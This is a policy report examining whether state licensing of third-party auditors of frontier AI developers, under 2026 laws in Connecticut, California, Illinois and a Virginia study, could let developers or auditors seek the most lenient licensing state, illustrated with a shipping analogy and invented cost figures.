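# Would state licensing of frontier AI auditors lead developers to seek the most lenient state?

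## Who audits AI developers, who licenses the auditors, and where a choice arises

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and outside organisations have begun to examine them. In 2026 Connecticut and California each passed a law under which a state body will approve private auditors of AI systems, and the Virginia General Assembly ordered a study that may cover a Virginia licensing scheme. If more than one government can approve an auditor, a developer may prefer the one that requires the least, and governments may compete to be the most lenient.

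Suppose that in 2029 a developer sells one model throughout the United States and wants an outside audit. Two firms offer one. Connecticut has approved Alder, and California has approved Birch. Birch asks for six weeks, interviews with staff and the records of every safety test, because California requires all of this. Alder asks for ten days and a set of summaries, which Connecticut accepts. The developer hires Alder. Did it choose a lenient auditor or a lenient state? And would Alder's report be of any use to it in California or Ohio?

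The firms and the contrast between the states are invented. Neither programme has opened, so nobody yet knows which will be stricter. Connecticut's pilot begins in October 2027 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). In California, a state agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

### What an audit examines

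Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by auditors with access to non-public information. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions, because a model that is never sold can still do damage if staff use it internally or someone steals it.

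Auditors in this field do two quite different jobs, and much of the later argument depends on which one an auditor is doing.

One kind of audit, the compliance audit, checks whether a developer did what its safety framework promises. Several laws require large developers to publish such a framework, which explains how the company handles catastrophic risks. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of the law that Illinois adopted in July 2026, the framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company will apply, and a review of those safeguards before it releases a model. Illinois now requires a compliance audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the purpose of such audits as confirming that companies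 comply with their own standards.

The other job is the safety assessment, in which the auditor judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. Suppose a framework commits the developer to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60. A model scores 55, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The compliance auditor checks the test record and reports that the company kept its commitment. The safety assessor asks why the threshold is 60, whether the test measures anything that would matter to a real attacker, and whether the safeguards would stop one. A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit, probably more easily than a developer with an ambitious one.

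The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, distinguishes the two jobs most clearly. Large developers would hire a third party each year to report whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a continuing assessment of whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Only the adequacy assessment would require a licensed auditor. For the compliance audit, a developer could hire any competent firm with which it has no financial ties.

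Compliance can also mean following the law, in which case the developer does not set the standard it is audited against. An earlier draft of California's law took this approach. According to the analysis of *SB 813* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state commission would have published a "minimum compliance standard" tied to state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed it. Legislators dropped both terms before the bill passed.

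Safety assessors have more room to be lenient than compliance auditors. A lenient compliance auditor can read fewer records, accept the company's word more often, or stretch the meaning of "substantially". A lenient safety assessor can do all of that and also choose an undemanding test or a generous definition of acceptable risk. Whoever licenses safety assessors must therefore decide which tests and definitions to accept, and two conscientious governments could easily decide differently.

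Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Two auditors could therefore apply the same standard to the same model and both report that it passed, based on very different evidence.

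### What a licence adds

Illinois requires an audit of AI developers but does not license the auditors. An auditor must show competence and have no financial interest in the developer. CPA Practice Advisor points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that these are the only qualifications, and that Illinois has no register of auditors and no board to admit or discipline them.

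In this report, a licence is a government's approval of an auditor, whatever the statute calls it, and the licensor is the government body that grants it. California "designates" auditors and Connecticut "approves" them. Both states call a licensed auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO).

A licensor first controls who can become an auditor. Under the federal bill, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, procedure for prescribing corrections and staff qualifications. A Commerce Department official would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Connecticut leaves more to applicants, who name the risks they will check for and propose their own definition of an acceptable level for each. The state's consumer protection department then approves no more than five auditors. Much of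 Connecticut's strictness will therefore depend on which proposals its officials reject. California's agency must consider, among other things, whether an auditor has enough technical expertise and stays free of control by the company it assesses. The auditor may charge that company a market-rate fee, but the fee may not depend on the result.

Connecticut and California both supervise the auditors they approve by requiring annual reports. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would go further. An auditor would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the government could order another assessment to check the findings.

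Finally, a licensor can revoke a licence, and the federal bill's rule is stricter on auditors than Connecticut's. In Connecticut the commissioner *may* revoke a licence if, for example, a verified model causes the kind of harm the auditor was checking for and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the auditor's methods. Under the federal bill the official *must* revoke the licence if models that the auditor verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the shortfall resulted from the developer's failure to carry out that remedy.

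The power to withdraw a licence makes the other licensing rules effective, because an auditor that fears losing its licence has a reason to displease a paying client. But an auditor will fear this loss only if it cannot replace the licence with an equally useful one from another state.

### The chain, and two kinds of shopping

Four parties are involved: the licensor, the auditor, the developer and the state of use. The licensor approves and supervises the auditor. The auditor examines the developer, which usually pays for the audit. A state of use is any state where people buy or use the developer's model, regardless of which state licensed the auditor. In the opening case, Connecticut is the licensor and all fifty states are states of use. Most of the people a careless audit would endanger live outside Connecticut and can't vote there.

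The developer's choice of Alder over Birch may involve either of two kinds of shopping.

A developer engages in *auditor shopping* when it chooses the auditor that will demand the least of it. This can happen even with only one licensor. Connecticut, for example, may approve up to five auditors, and a developer could interview them all and hire the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from "shopping for favorable auditors".

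In *licensor shopping*, a developer or an auditor chooses the government with the most lenient licensing terms. A developer does this by insisting on an auditor licensed by that government, and an auditor does it by applying for a licence there, perhaps with no particular client in mind.

Choosing an auditor is separate from choosing a licensor, although a developer that hires Alder gets both Alder's habits and Connecticut's supervision. If Birch also obtains a Connecticut licence, the developer can change licensor without changing auditor by asking Birch to do the audit under Connecticut's terms. If Connecticut and California instead adopt identical rules and enforce them identically, the developer may still prefer Alder because its staff are less inquisitive. That is auditor shopping, and merging the two licensing offices would not prevent it.

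Rules on who picks and pays the auditor address auditor shopping, but they do little about a government that licenses weak auditors.

### What licensor shopping needs

Licensor shopping can happen only if four conditions hold together.

There must be **more than one licensor**. Connecticut and California are on course to meet this condition. The federal bill would provide for only one federal licensor, an official in the Commerce Department.

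The licensors must **differ in strictness**, in a way that developers or auditors can see. The difference may be in the statute, as with "may" and "must" above, or in practice, such as how many applications an office rejects, how closely it reads the annual reports, or whether it has ever revoked a licence. Differences in practice are harder for an outsider to detect, though probably not for an auditor that deals with both offices.

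The developer or the auditor must be free to choose among the licensors. A rule that tied each developer to its home state's licensor would remove most of this freedom, at least until the developer moved. So would a rule that had the government assign the auditor. Where audits are voluntary, the developer can also choose not to be audited. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes California's framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary.

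The licence must also have **recognition** in the other states whose requirements the developer has to meet. Recognition means that one state accepts a licence granted by another, or an audit that relies on such a licence. If California gives no weight to Alder's report, the developer can use it in Connecticut but must still satisfy California separately. If every state accepts the report, the developer needs only an auditor licensed by the most lenient state. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model and sponsored California's bill, favours broad recognition in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. It proposes that each state run its own process and recognise the outcomes and standards of the others, as states do with drivers' licences. Connecticut has asked its officials to recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states where that would be appropriate and advantageous.

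Insurers and customers, as well as legislatures, can recognise a state's licence. An insurer in Ohio recognises Connecticut's licence for its own purposes when it lowers a developer's premium because of Alder's report, and a hospital does the same when it buys the model because of that report. Insurers and customers may look closely at who licensed the auditor, or they may check only that there is a certificate.

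The four conditions together make shopping possible, but developers might not want to do it. A developer might, for example, prefer a demanding auditor for the sake of its reputation.

### The same chain in shipping

Shipping has a similar chain, with decades of evidence about how people behave in it. A shipowner registers a ship in a country, the flag state, whose law governs the ship. The flag state must ensure that the ship meets international safety rules, but it often leaves the inspection to a classification society, a private body that the owner pays.

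According to *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), a classification society inspects ships against its own technical rules and issues class certificates. It also inspects ships against international, regional and national requirements and issues certificates on behalf of the flag state. A society that a flag state has authorised to act for it in this way is called a recognised organisation. The rules of IACS members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

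The ship then sails to other countries, called port states. Under port-state control, their officials can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if they find it unsafe.

| Role | AI | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Government that approves the inspector | Licensor | Flag state |
| Private body that inspects | Auditor | Classification society |
| Business that pays for the inspection | Frontier developer | Shipowner |
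| Government of the place exposed to the risk | State of use | Port state |
| Choice of a lenient inspector | Auditor shopping | Owner picks an easy classification society |
| Choice of a lenient government | Licensor shopping | Owner picks an easy flag |

The comparison with shipping is imperfect. A shipowner's choice of flag determines the law that governs the ship, even on matters unrelated to inspection, whereas hiring Alder does not subject a developer to Connecticut law in general. Classification societies check ships against rules written by the societies or by governments, while a compliance auditor in Illinois checks a developer against a document the developer wrote. A ship also has to come into port, where officials can board and detain it, but a model reaches its users over a network.

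## What the state laws of 2026 let a developer choose

In the example of Alder and Birch, the developer wanted a licensed auditor, but the state laws passed in 2026 give developers little reason to want one. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, but it does not license auditors. Connecticut and California will license auditors, but neither state requires any developer to use them.

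Four laws matter here. Illinois has the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates the IVO licence, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Connecticut's pilot is section 47 of *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut section 47 |
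|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by January 2028 | The same agency registers them, with no prior test of competence | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five |
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly from January 2028, for large frontier developers | No | No, but auditors who do certain audits must register from January 2029 | No |
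| What is a favourable audit worth? | No legal benefit, though a bad one invites penalties | Relevant in a lawsuit over harm, if the auditor followed an identified standard | No legal benefit | Admissible in some private lawsuits |
| Who picks and pays? | The developer | The developer, at market rates | The developer, at a reasonable fee | No rule; presumably the developer |
| Does another state's licence or audit count? | No provision; only designated federal law | An audit report may count if it meets California's own requirements | No general provision | Not yet; officials must recommend legislation by the end of 2028 |

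### The one compulsory audit

The Illinois requirement applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company must hire an independent third party every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks only compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in section 15, or the whistleblower rules in section 20. In principle, a developer could neglect both and still get a clean report. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly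 than the text does, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

This is a compliance audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must also check that the framework covers ten listed topics, including the theft of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

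The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. No official checks this beforehand. The attorney general could argue afterwards that a report from an unqualified firm was not the audit the Act requires, and sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

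Illinois will keep a register of developers, though not of auditors. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement every year with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

New York also nearly required an audit. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of the state's RAISE Act would have made large developers hire a third party to audit their compliance each year and publish a redacted report, but the amended law dropped this clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* places the clause in the bill as introduced, so the two accounts may differ on when it was removed, though they agree that it was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California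 requires independent audits.

Section 8898.4(a)(3) of California's SB 813, as enacted, states that the new chapter does not require any company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or selling a model in the state. Verification is also voluntary in Connecticut, where the auditors' rules apply to "persons seeking verification".

### Who approves auditors

Connecticut's applicants define acceptable risk for themselves and must also propose metrics, target levels, and the data behind the targets. Suppose two firms apply to verify that models give little help with cyberattacks. One would pass any model that completes no more than 5% of a set of test intrusions, while the other would allow 40%. Section 47 contains no minimum that would exclude the 40% proposal. Applicants must explain how their methods align with outside standards, such as those of the federal National Institute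 of Standards and Technology, but only "where appropriate". If the department approved both firms, a developer could choose between their definitions of safety without leaving Connecticut.

The department may turn out to be strict. It can ask applicants for any further information it wants, and it can accept only five of them. But it must run the pilot "within available appropriations", and the department, which also registers e-cigarette dealers, would have to do difficult technical work to decide whether 5% is a sensible threshold.

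An earlier version of the pilot appears to have given auditors less discretion. Section 47 replaced section 33 of Public Act 26-15, formerly Senate Bill 5. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) treats the two versions as substantially similar, but it describes the older pilot as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Under section 47, auditors instead measure models against "standards reflecting best practices", and the applicants largely decide what those are.

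In California, too, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Government Operations Agency will decide what to accept. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation.

The register under AB 1405 is a much lighter form of control. From January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, a firm files its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its operating procedure, with references to the standards it applies. The agency issues a number and publishes the details, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registered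 auditors must obey rules on independence and record-keeping, and the agency can remove those that break them. It may also adopt stricter professional standards later. For now, registration is hardly a licence, if a licence means that the government has judged an auditor fit for the work.

Virginia considered a bill far closer to a licence. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as a committee proposed it in January, would have required anyone acting as an IVO in the state to get approval from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency. Applicants would have defined acceptable risk themselves, under a provision worded almost the same as Connecticut's. The revocation rule was harsher than Connecticut's, because the agency would have had to withdraw the licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the auditor was meant to prevent, though it could have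 let the auditor fix the problem first.

Legislators replaced that scheme with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) direct the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, taking account of what other states do. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider a licensing scheme. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. Legislators backed the study by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), and it had a budget of $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Virginia does not yet license IVOs.

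### What a favourable audit is worth

Illinois gives a developer no presumption or defence for a good audit report. Within 30 days of receiving any report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general, who can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer is therefore paying for a report that the state may use as evidence against it, and a bad one could be expensive. That seems a good reason to look for an auditor who will write down less. The state could not easily spot a lenient audit, because the developer may redact trade secrets and security details even from the copy that officials can request.

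Connecticut does offer a limited benefit. A developer can present its verification in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that a model caused, and only for a risk within the scope the state approved. The verification is inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action. The Office of Legislative Research interprets the law as also denying the benefit to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the auditor or failed to make a correction the auditor required.

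These limits apply only to evidence from auditors that Connecticut has approved. Section 47 has no rule about other auditors' reports, so a court would presumably handle those under the ordinary rules of evidence. A developer that expected Connecticut's attorney general to sue it might therefore do better with an unlicensed auditor, since section 47 would not keep that auditor's report out of the case.

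Under California's section 8898.4(b), a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may consider that an audit followed a standard identified under the new chapter. That fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so the developer can still lose.

Two details of the wording reduce the value of a California licence. First, the subsection refers to the standard that the auditor followed and does not require the auditor to be a designated IVO. On a literal reading, Alder could follow a California standard without holding a California licence, and its audit would be as relevant as Birch's, though a jury might still trust Birch more. Second, the rule covers the fact that an audit happened, whatever the auditor concluded. An injured person could perhaps rely on it too, for example to show that the developer had hired an auditor and then ignored its warnings.

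Outside Connecticut, the value of Alder's report to the developer would depend on the state. It would help in a California lawsuit if Alder had followed a standard that California had identified. In Ohio, each court, insurer or customer would decide how much weight to give it.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The state does not assign the auditor under any of the four laws. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor, and the fee may not depend on the result. This rule bans the most direct form of pressure, but the developer may still decline to hire the same firm the next year. The Illinois Act does not limit how often a developer may change auditors or require it to explain a change.

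The developer also has some control over how the Illinois audit proceeds. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. A developer would presumably prefer an auditor that accepted tight restrictions to one that argued about them.

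California likewise forbids IVOs to take fees that depend on the result, and AB 1405 adds further restrictions for covered audits. A registered auditor may not review systems that it designed or ran for the client. It may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the area under audit within the previous 12 months, and the people doing the audit may not negotiate for jobs with the client during it.

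Connecticut's section contains no rule on fees. Applicants must describe their own policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and the commissioner may withdraw approval from an auditor that is not independent. One approved auditor could therefore forbid fees that depend on the result while another had a looser policy, unless the department insisted on a common rule.

### Whether another state's approval counts

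Illinois accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own. Under section 17, the emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead. To qualify, a federal rule must have incident-reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of Illinois, and must aim to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on equivalent or stricter terms. A developer that declares that it intends to follow a designated rule complies with the Illinois Act to the extent that it complies with that rule. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed it.

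Section 17 contains no such provision for the laws of other states. A Connecticut licence neither entitles an auditor to do the Illinois audit nor disqualifies the auditor from doing it.

California's nearest equivalent is section 8898.1(h) of SB 813. The agency must try to reduce duplicated work, including by letting people use audits and similar reports that they prepared for "substantially similar requirements", which could be another state's requirements or a private standard. But the report must also satisfy the requirements of section 8898.1 itself. Alder's ten-day audit would not become acceptable to California merely because Connecticut had accepted it.

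The clause is also narrow. Section 8898.1 covers how auditors apply for designation and how the agency judges them. It places no audit duty on developers, so a developer could not use an old report to satisfy one. The clause's most natural use is to let an auditor support its application with an assurance report it had already obtained for another purpose. The clause applies to reports and does not provide for accepting another state's licence.

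AB 1405 has no general rule for auditors on other states' registers, but it makes one exception, for accountants. Those with a California licence satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards. The same applies to people who may practise under Article 5.1 of the state's accountancy law, which probably includes accountants licensed elsewhere, though they would still have to register.

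It is unclear whether auditors doing the Illinois audit will also have to register in California. California already requires large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework. An auditor who tests the framework's controls for Illinois is therefore testing controls that California law also requires, so the work may well be a covered audit. But AB 1405 exempts any audit required under another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". The Illinois duty begins in 2028 and California's registration duty in 2029. The agency or a court would have to decide whether "another statute" includes one from Illinois, and whether the relevant date is 2029 or earlier. Even if registration is required, every auditor would have to join the same register on the same terms, whatever other licences it held.

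Connecticut has postponed the question until its officials have evaluated the pilot and surveyed what other states do. For now, only auditors in the pilot count as IVOs. Neither Connecticut's Section 47 nor California's SB 813 requires applicants to be based in the state, so Birch could apply for both licences.

### What a developer can shop for

As of December 2026, no state licence for auditors is available. It is more useful to consider which licences will be available in 2029, when the Illinois audit requirement will be in force and, if all goes to plan, both licensors will be operating.

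In the same example, a third firm, Cedar, has no licence from any state. The developer may hire Alder, Birch or Cedar for its Illinois audit, provided that the firm is competent and has no financial interest in the developer. Alder's Connecticut licence makes no difference, however lenient its terms. A developer that wanted an easy audit would look for the firm with the least curious staff, which may well be Cedar.

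So the compulsory audit leaves plenty of room for auditor shopping and none for licensor shopping, since there is no licensor.

A developer seeking a voluntary audit will be free to choose between two licensors, Connecticut and California, which may well differ in strictness. It gains little by choosing the more lenient one. A Connecticut verification would help in certain private lawsuits, and a California licence might impress a jury, but neither fulfils any legal duty. A developer that dislikes both states' terms can go without. One that does want a licensed auditor probably wants to persuade an insurer, a customer or a court that its model is safe, and a licence that is obviously easy to get could fail to do that.

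Auditors may have more reason than developers to seek a lenient state. Illinois asks them for demonstrated competence but provides no official way to show it, and a licence from any state would be convenient proof. A firm that wanted a licence only for this purpose would apply wherever approval was easiest. Illinois's attorney general would not have to accept the licence as proof, but might be slow to challenge a firm that another state had approved. This is probably the closest thing to licensor shopping under the present laws.

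Developers may be able to choose between the two licensors for only about three years. Connecticut's pilot ends on 31 March 2031 unless the legislature extends it, and the estimate assumes that California approves its first auditors in early 2028.

### The amendment that would change this

The change to watch for is an amendment to section 10(d) of the Illinois Act that would require a licensed auditor for the annual audit but accept a licence from any state. A developer could then meet its legal duty by hiring an auditor licensed in the state with the easiest terms.

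Both halves of the amendment matter. If Illinois required a licence but accepted only its own, developers could choose only among auditors that Illinois had approved. If it recognised other states' licences but did not require a licence, Cedar could still do the audit.

Such an amendment could easily look like a tightening of the law. Critics already point out that Illinois lets anyone competent do the audit, and licensing is the obvious remedy. Setting up a licensing office in Illinois would cost money, and Connecticut and California will have lists of approved auditors by then. A legislator who wanted a quick improvement could add one sentence to the law accepting both lists, which would give developers a reason to care which state was more lenient. Section 17 words the amendment more carefully, so that Illinois would accept another state's licence only if its terms were substantially equivalent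 to Illinois's own or stricter, but Illinois would first need licensing terms of its own for the comparison.

California could also make licensor shopping possible by requiring an IVO audit and recognising audits by other states' licensees. People who follow the field expect compulsory audits to spread. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Whether a new requirement led to licensor shopping would depend on which states' licences it accepted.

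Reciprocity between Connecticut and California would matter less on its own, because no developer has to use a licensed auditor. It could still help a weak auditor, since a firm that failed to win one of Connecticut's five places could get a California licence and have the same status in Connecticut's courts as the firms that won a place.

Several of these decisions are due at almost the same time. Connecticut's recommendations on reciprocity are due by 31 December 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish its first report on the Act, with any changes it recommends, by 1 January 2029, the day California's registration duty begins.

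## The case that developers would seek the most lenient licensor

Suppose Illinois makes that amendment, so that from 2030 large developers must hire a licensed auditor but may choose one licensed by any state. The argument that developers would seek the most lenient licensor, and that states would encourage them, requires only that developers, auditors and states each look after their own interests, not that anyone is corrupt.

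A developer chooses its own auditor and wants an audit that is cheap, quick and unlikely to delay a release. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside firms that the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

An auditor has a reason to please the developer even if its fee can't depend on the result, because it wants next year's contract. More than 100 people who work in the field called for such a rule on fees in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will lose him future work, and argues that the forum's independence guidelines can't deal with this kind of pressure.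 Some evaluators also depend on developers for the resources to do their work. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran one inquiry on $400,000 worth of AI usage credits, which OpenAI paid for.

Auditors must then decide which licence to hold. Birch can't match Alder's ten-day audit while California requires interviews and full test records. If Birch keeps losing clients to Alder, it will apply for a Connecticut licence too.

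Even a scrupulous auditor has this incentive. A lenient licence wouldn't oblige Birch to finish in ten days, so it could still take six weeks when it thought a model needed it. But once Birch held a Connecticut licence, it could no longer tell an impatient client that the state requires the interviews. They would be Birch's choice, and the client could ask it to drop them.

States can collect fees from the auditors they license and may attract some jobs, though probably not many, since neither Connecticut nor California requires an auditor to have an office in the state. Influence may matter more. A state whose licensees audit every large developer receives those auditors' annual reports and sets terms that affect the whole country. A state with strict terms and no licensees gets no reports and has no such influence. Connecticut could still compete despite its limit of five auditors, because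 five firms could probably audit every frontier developer in the United States.

A state can also be lenient without announcing it, for example by approving audits that cover very little. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

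Finally, the licensing state bears little of the harm from a careless audit. Connecticut has about 1% of the US population, so if a badly audited model hurt people across the country, officials who cared only about their own residents would consider only about 1% of the harm.

One lenient state is enough to cause the problem. If every state accepts every licence, developers can sell Californians models audited on Connecticut's more lenient terms, even if California keeps its own terms strict. California's strict terms would then do little for Californians, and its officials would have to choose between licensing hardly any auditors and loosening the terms to win auditors back.

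### How much a lenient licence could save

Some invented figures illustrate how large the incentive might be. An audit under a strict licence costs the developer $10 million in fees and staff time, and carries a 20% chance of a release delay that would cost $100 million. Under a lenient licence, the audit costs $4 million and the chance of the same delay is 5%.

| | Strict licence | Lenient licence |
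|---|---|---|
| Cost of scrutiny | $10m | $4m |
| Expected cost of delay | 20% × $100m = $20m | 5% × $100m = $5m |
| Total expected cost | $30m | $9m |

Choosing the lenient licence saves a developer $21 million. This leaves the developer better off unless the choice costs it at least that much in other ways, such as higher insurance premiums or the loss of cautious customers.

Developers would be most tempted to seek a lenient licensor when they are racing each other, because most of the saving comes from avoiding delay. With these probabilities, a developer would save $6 million plus 15% of whatever a delay would cost. If a delay cost nothing, a small loss of reputation could outweigh the $6 million. But if a rival released first and took the customers, a delay might cost $1 billion, and the saving would be $156 million.

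The extra delays under the strict licence may arise because the auditor is arguing about paperwork, or because it has found a dangerous fault that the lenient audit would have missed. The developer saves the same amount by avoiding either kind of delay, but avoiding the second kind leaves the public exposed to the fault.

Suppose that a third of the extra delays, or 5% of all audits, involve a real fault, and that each fault has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage if missed. The lenient licence then adds $50 million of expected damage to the public (5% × 2% × $50 billion), more than twice the $21 million it saves the developer. Connecticut's residents bear about $500,000 of that damage, so if the state collected $1 million in fees from the auditor, it would gain more than its residents would be expected to lose.

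A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would choose the strict licence, since $50 million is more than $21 million. Shopping for a lenient state is therefore most attractive to a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm, because it may not have $50 billion or because a court may decide that the hacker who misused the model is responsible.

### Who makes this argument

Several people and organisations have warned about auditor shopping. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, recommends in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require developers to hire independent evaluators. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out evaluators who "will ask the least of them and be most generous in their assessments". Its suggested remedies include government ratings of evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment.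 The warning carries some weight because Anthropic would itself be one of the companies choosing an evaluator.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, offers a second critique. It objects to all IVO schemes because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's risks.

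Both warnings concern the choice of auditor and don't show that developers would shop for a lenient *licensor*. Anthropic wrote its framework mainly for the federal government and assumes a single agency in charge, so there would be only one licensor. The essay's complaint about who pays would be just as strong if one government licensed every auditor.

The same is true of a complaint by Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance. In September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI companies to bring in outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess them, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her company would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but her point seems right.

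Credit ratings show that companies can shop for lenient auditors even when there is only one licensor. Rating agencies register with a single federal body, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them. Rhee (2021), in *Written Testimony of Professor Robert J. Rhee*, told Congress that this payment arrangement invites issuers to shop for good ratings. In 2020 there were nine registered agencies, and the largest three accounted for 95.1% of outstanding ratings. Rhee nevertheless warned against simply registering more agencies, because each new one might inflate its ratings to win business. A state that tried to improve AI auditing by licensing many more auditors could have the same problem.

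Nobody seems to have published the full argument about competing licensors of AI auditors. The closest work is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. Much of the IVO model rests on their proposal, in which a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators.

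On auditor shopping, Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. But they admit that some regulators might "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", and that governments might fail to stop them. As examples of failed oversight, they cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

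This answer works only if the private regulator can't choose who sets its targets. If it can, it may still compete by offering less protection, getting its licence from the government with the lowest targets. Hadfield and Clark worry that governments will be unwilling to regulate the technology industry or to pay for oversight. A state that earned fees and influence from its licensees would have a further reason to supervise badly, and might do so even if it could afford to supervise well.

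Their scheme mostly avoids this problem because a private regulator needs a licence from each jurisdiction in which it operates, so the government that approves the regulator is the one whose people are at risk. In one of their examples, three countries choose from seven private regulators of facial recognition. Country B rejects one because it distrusts that regulator's use of jury-like panels. A company that uses that regulator must stay out of Country B or hire a second one that B accepts.

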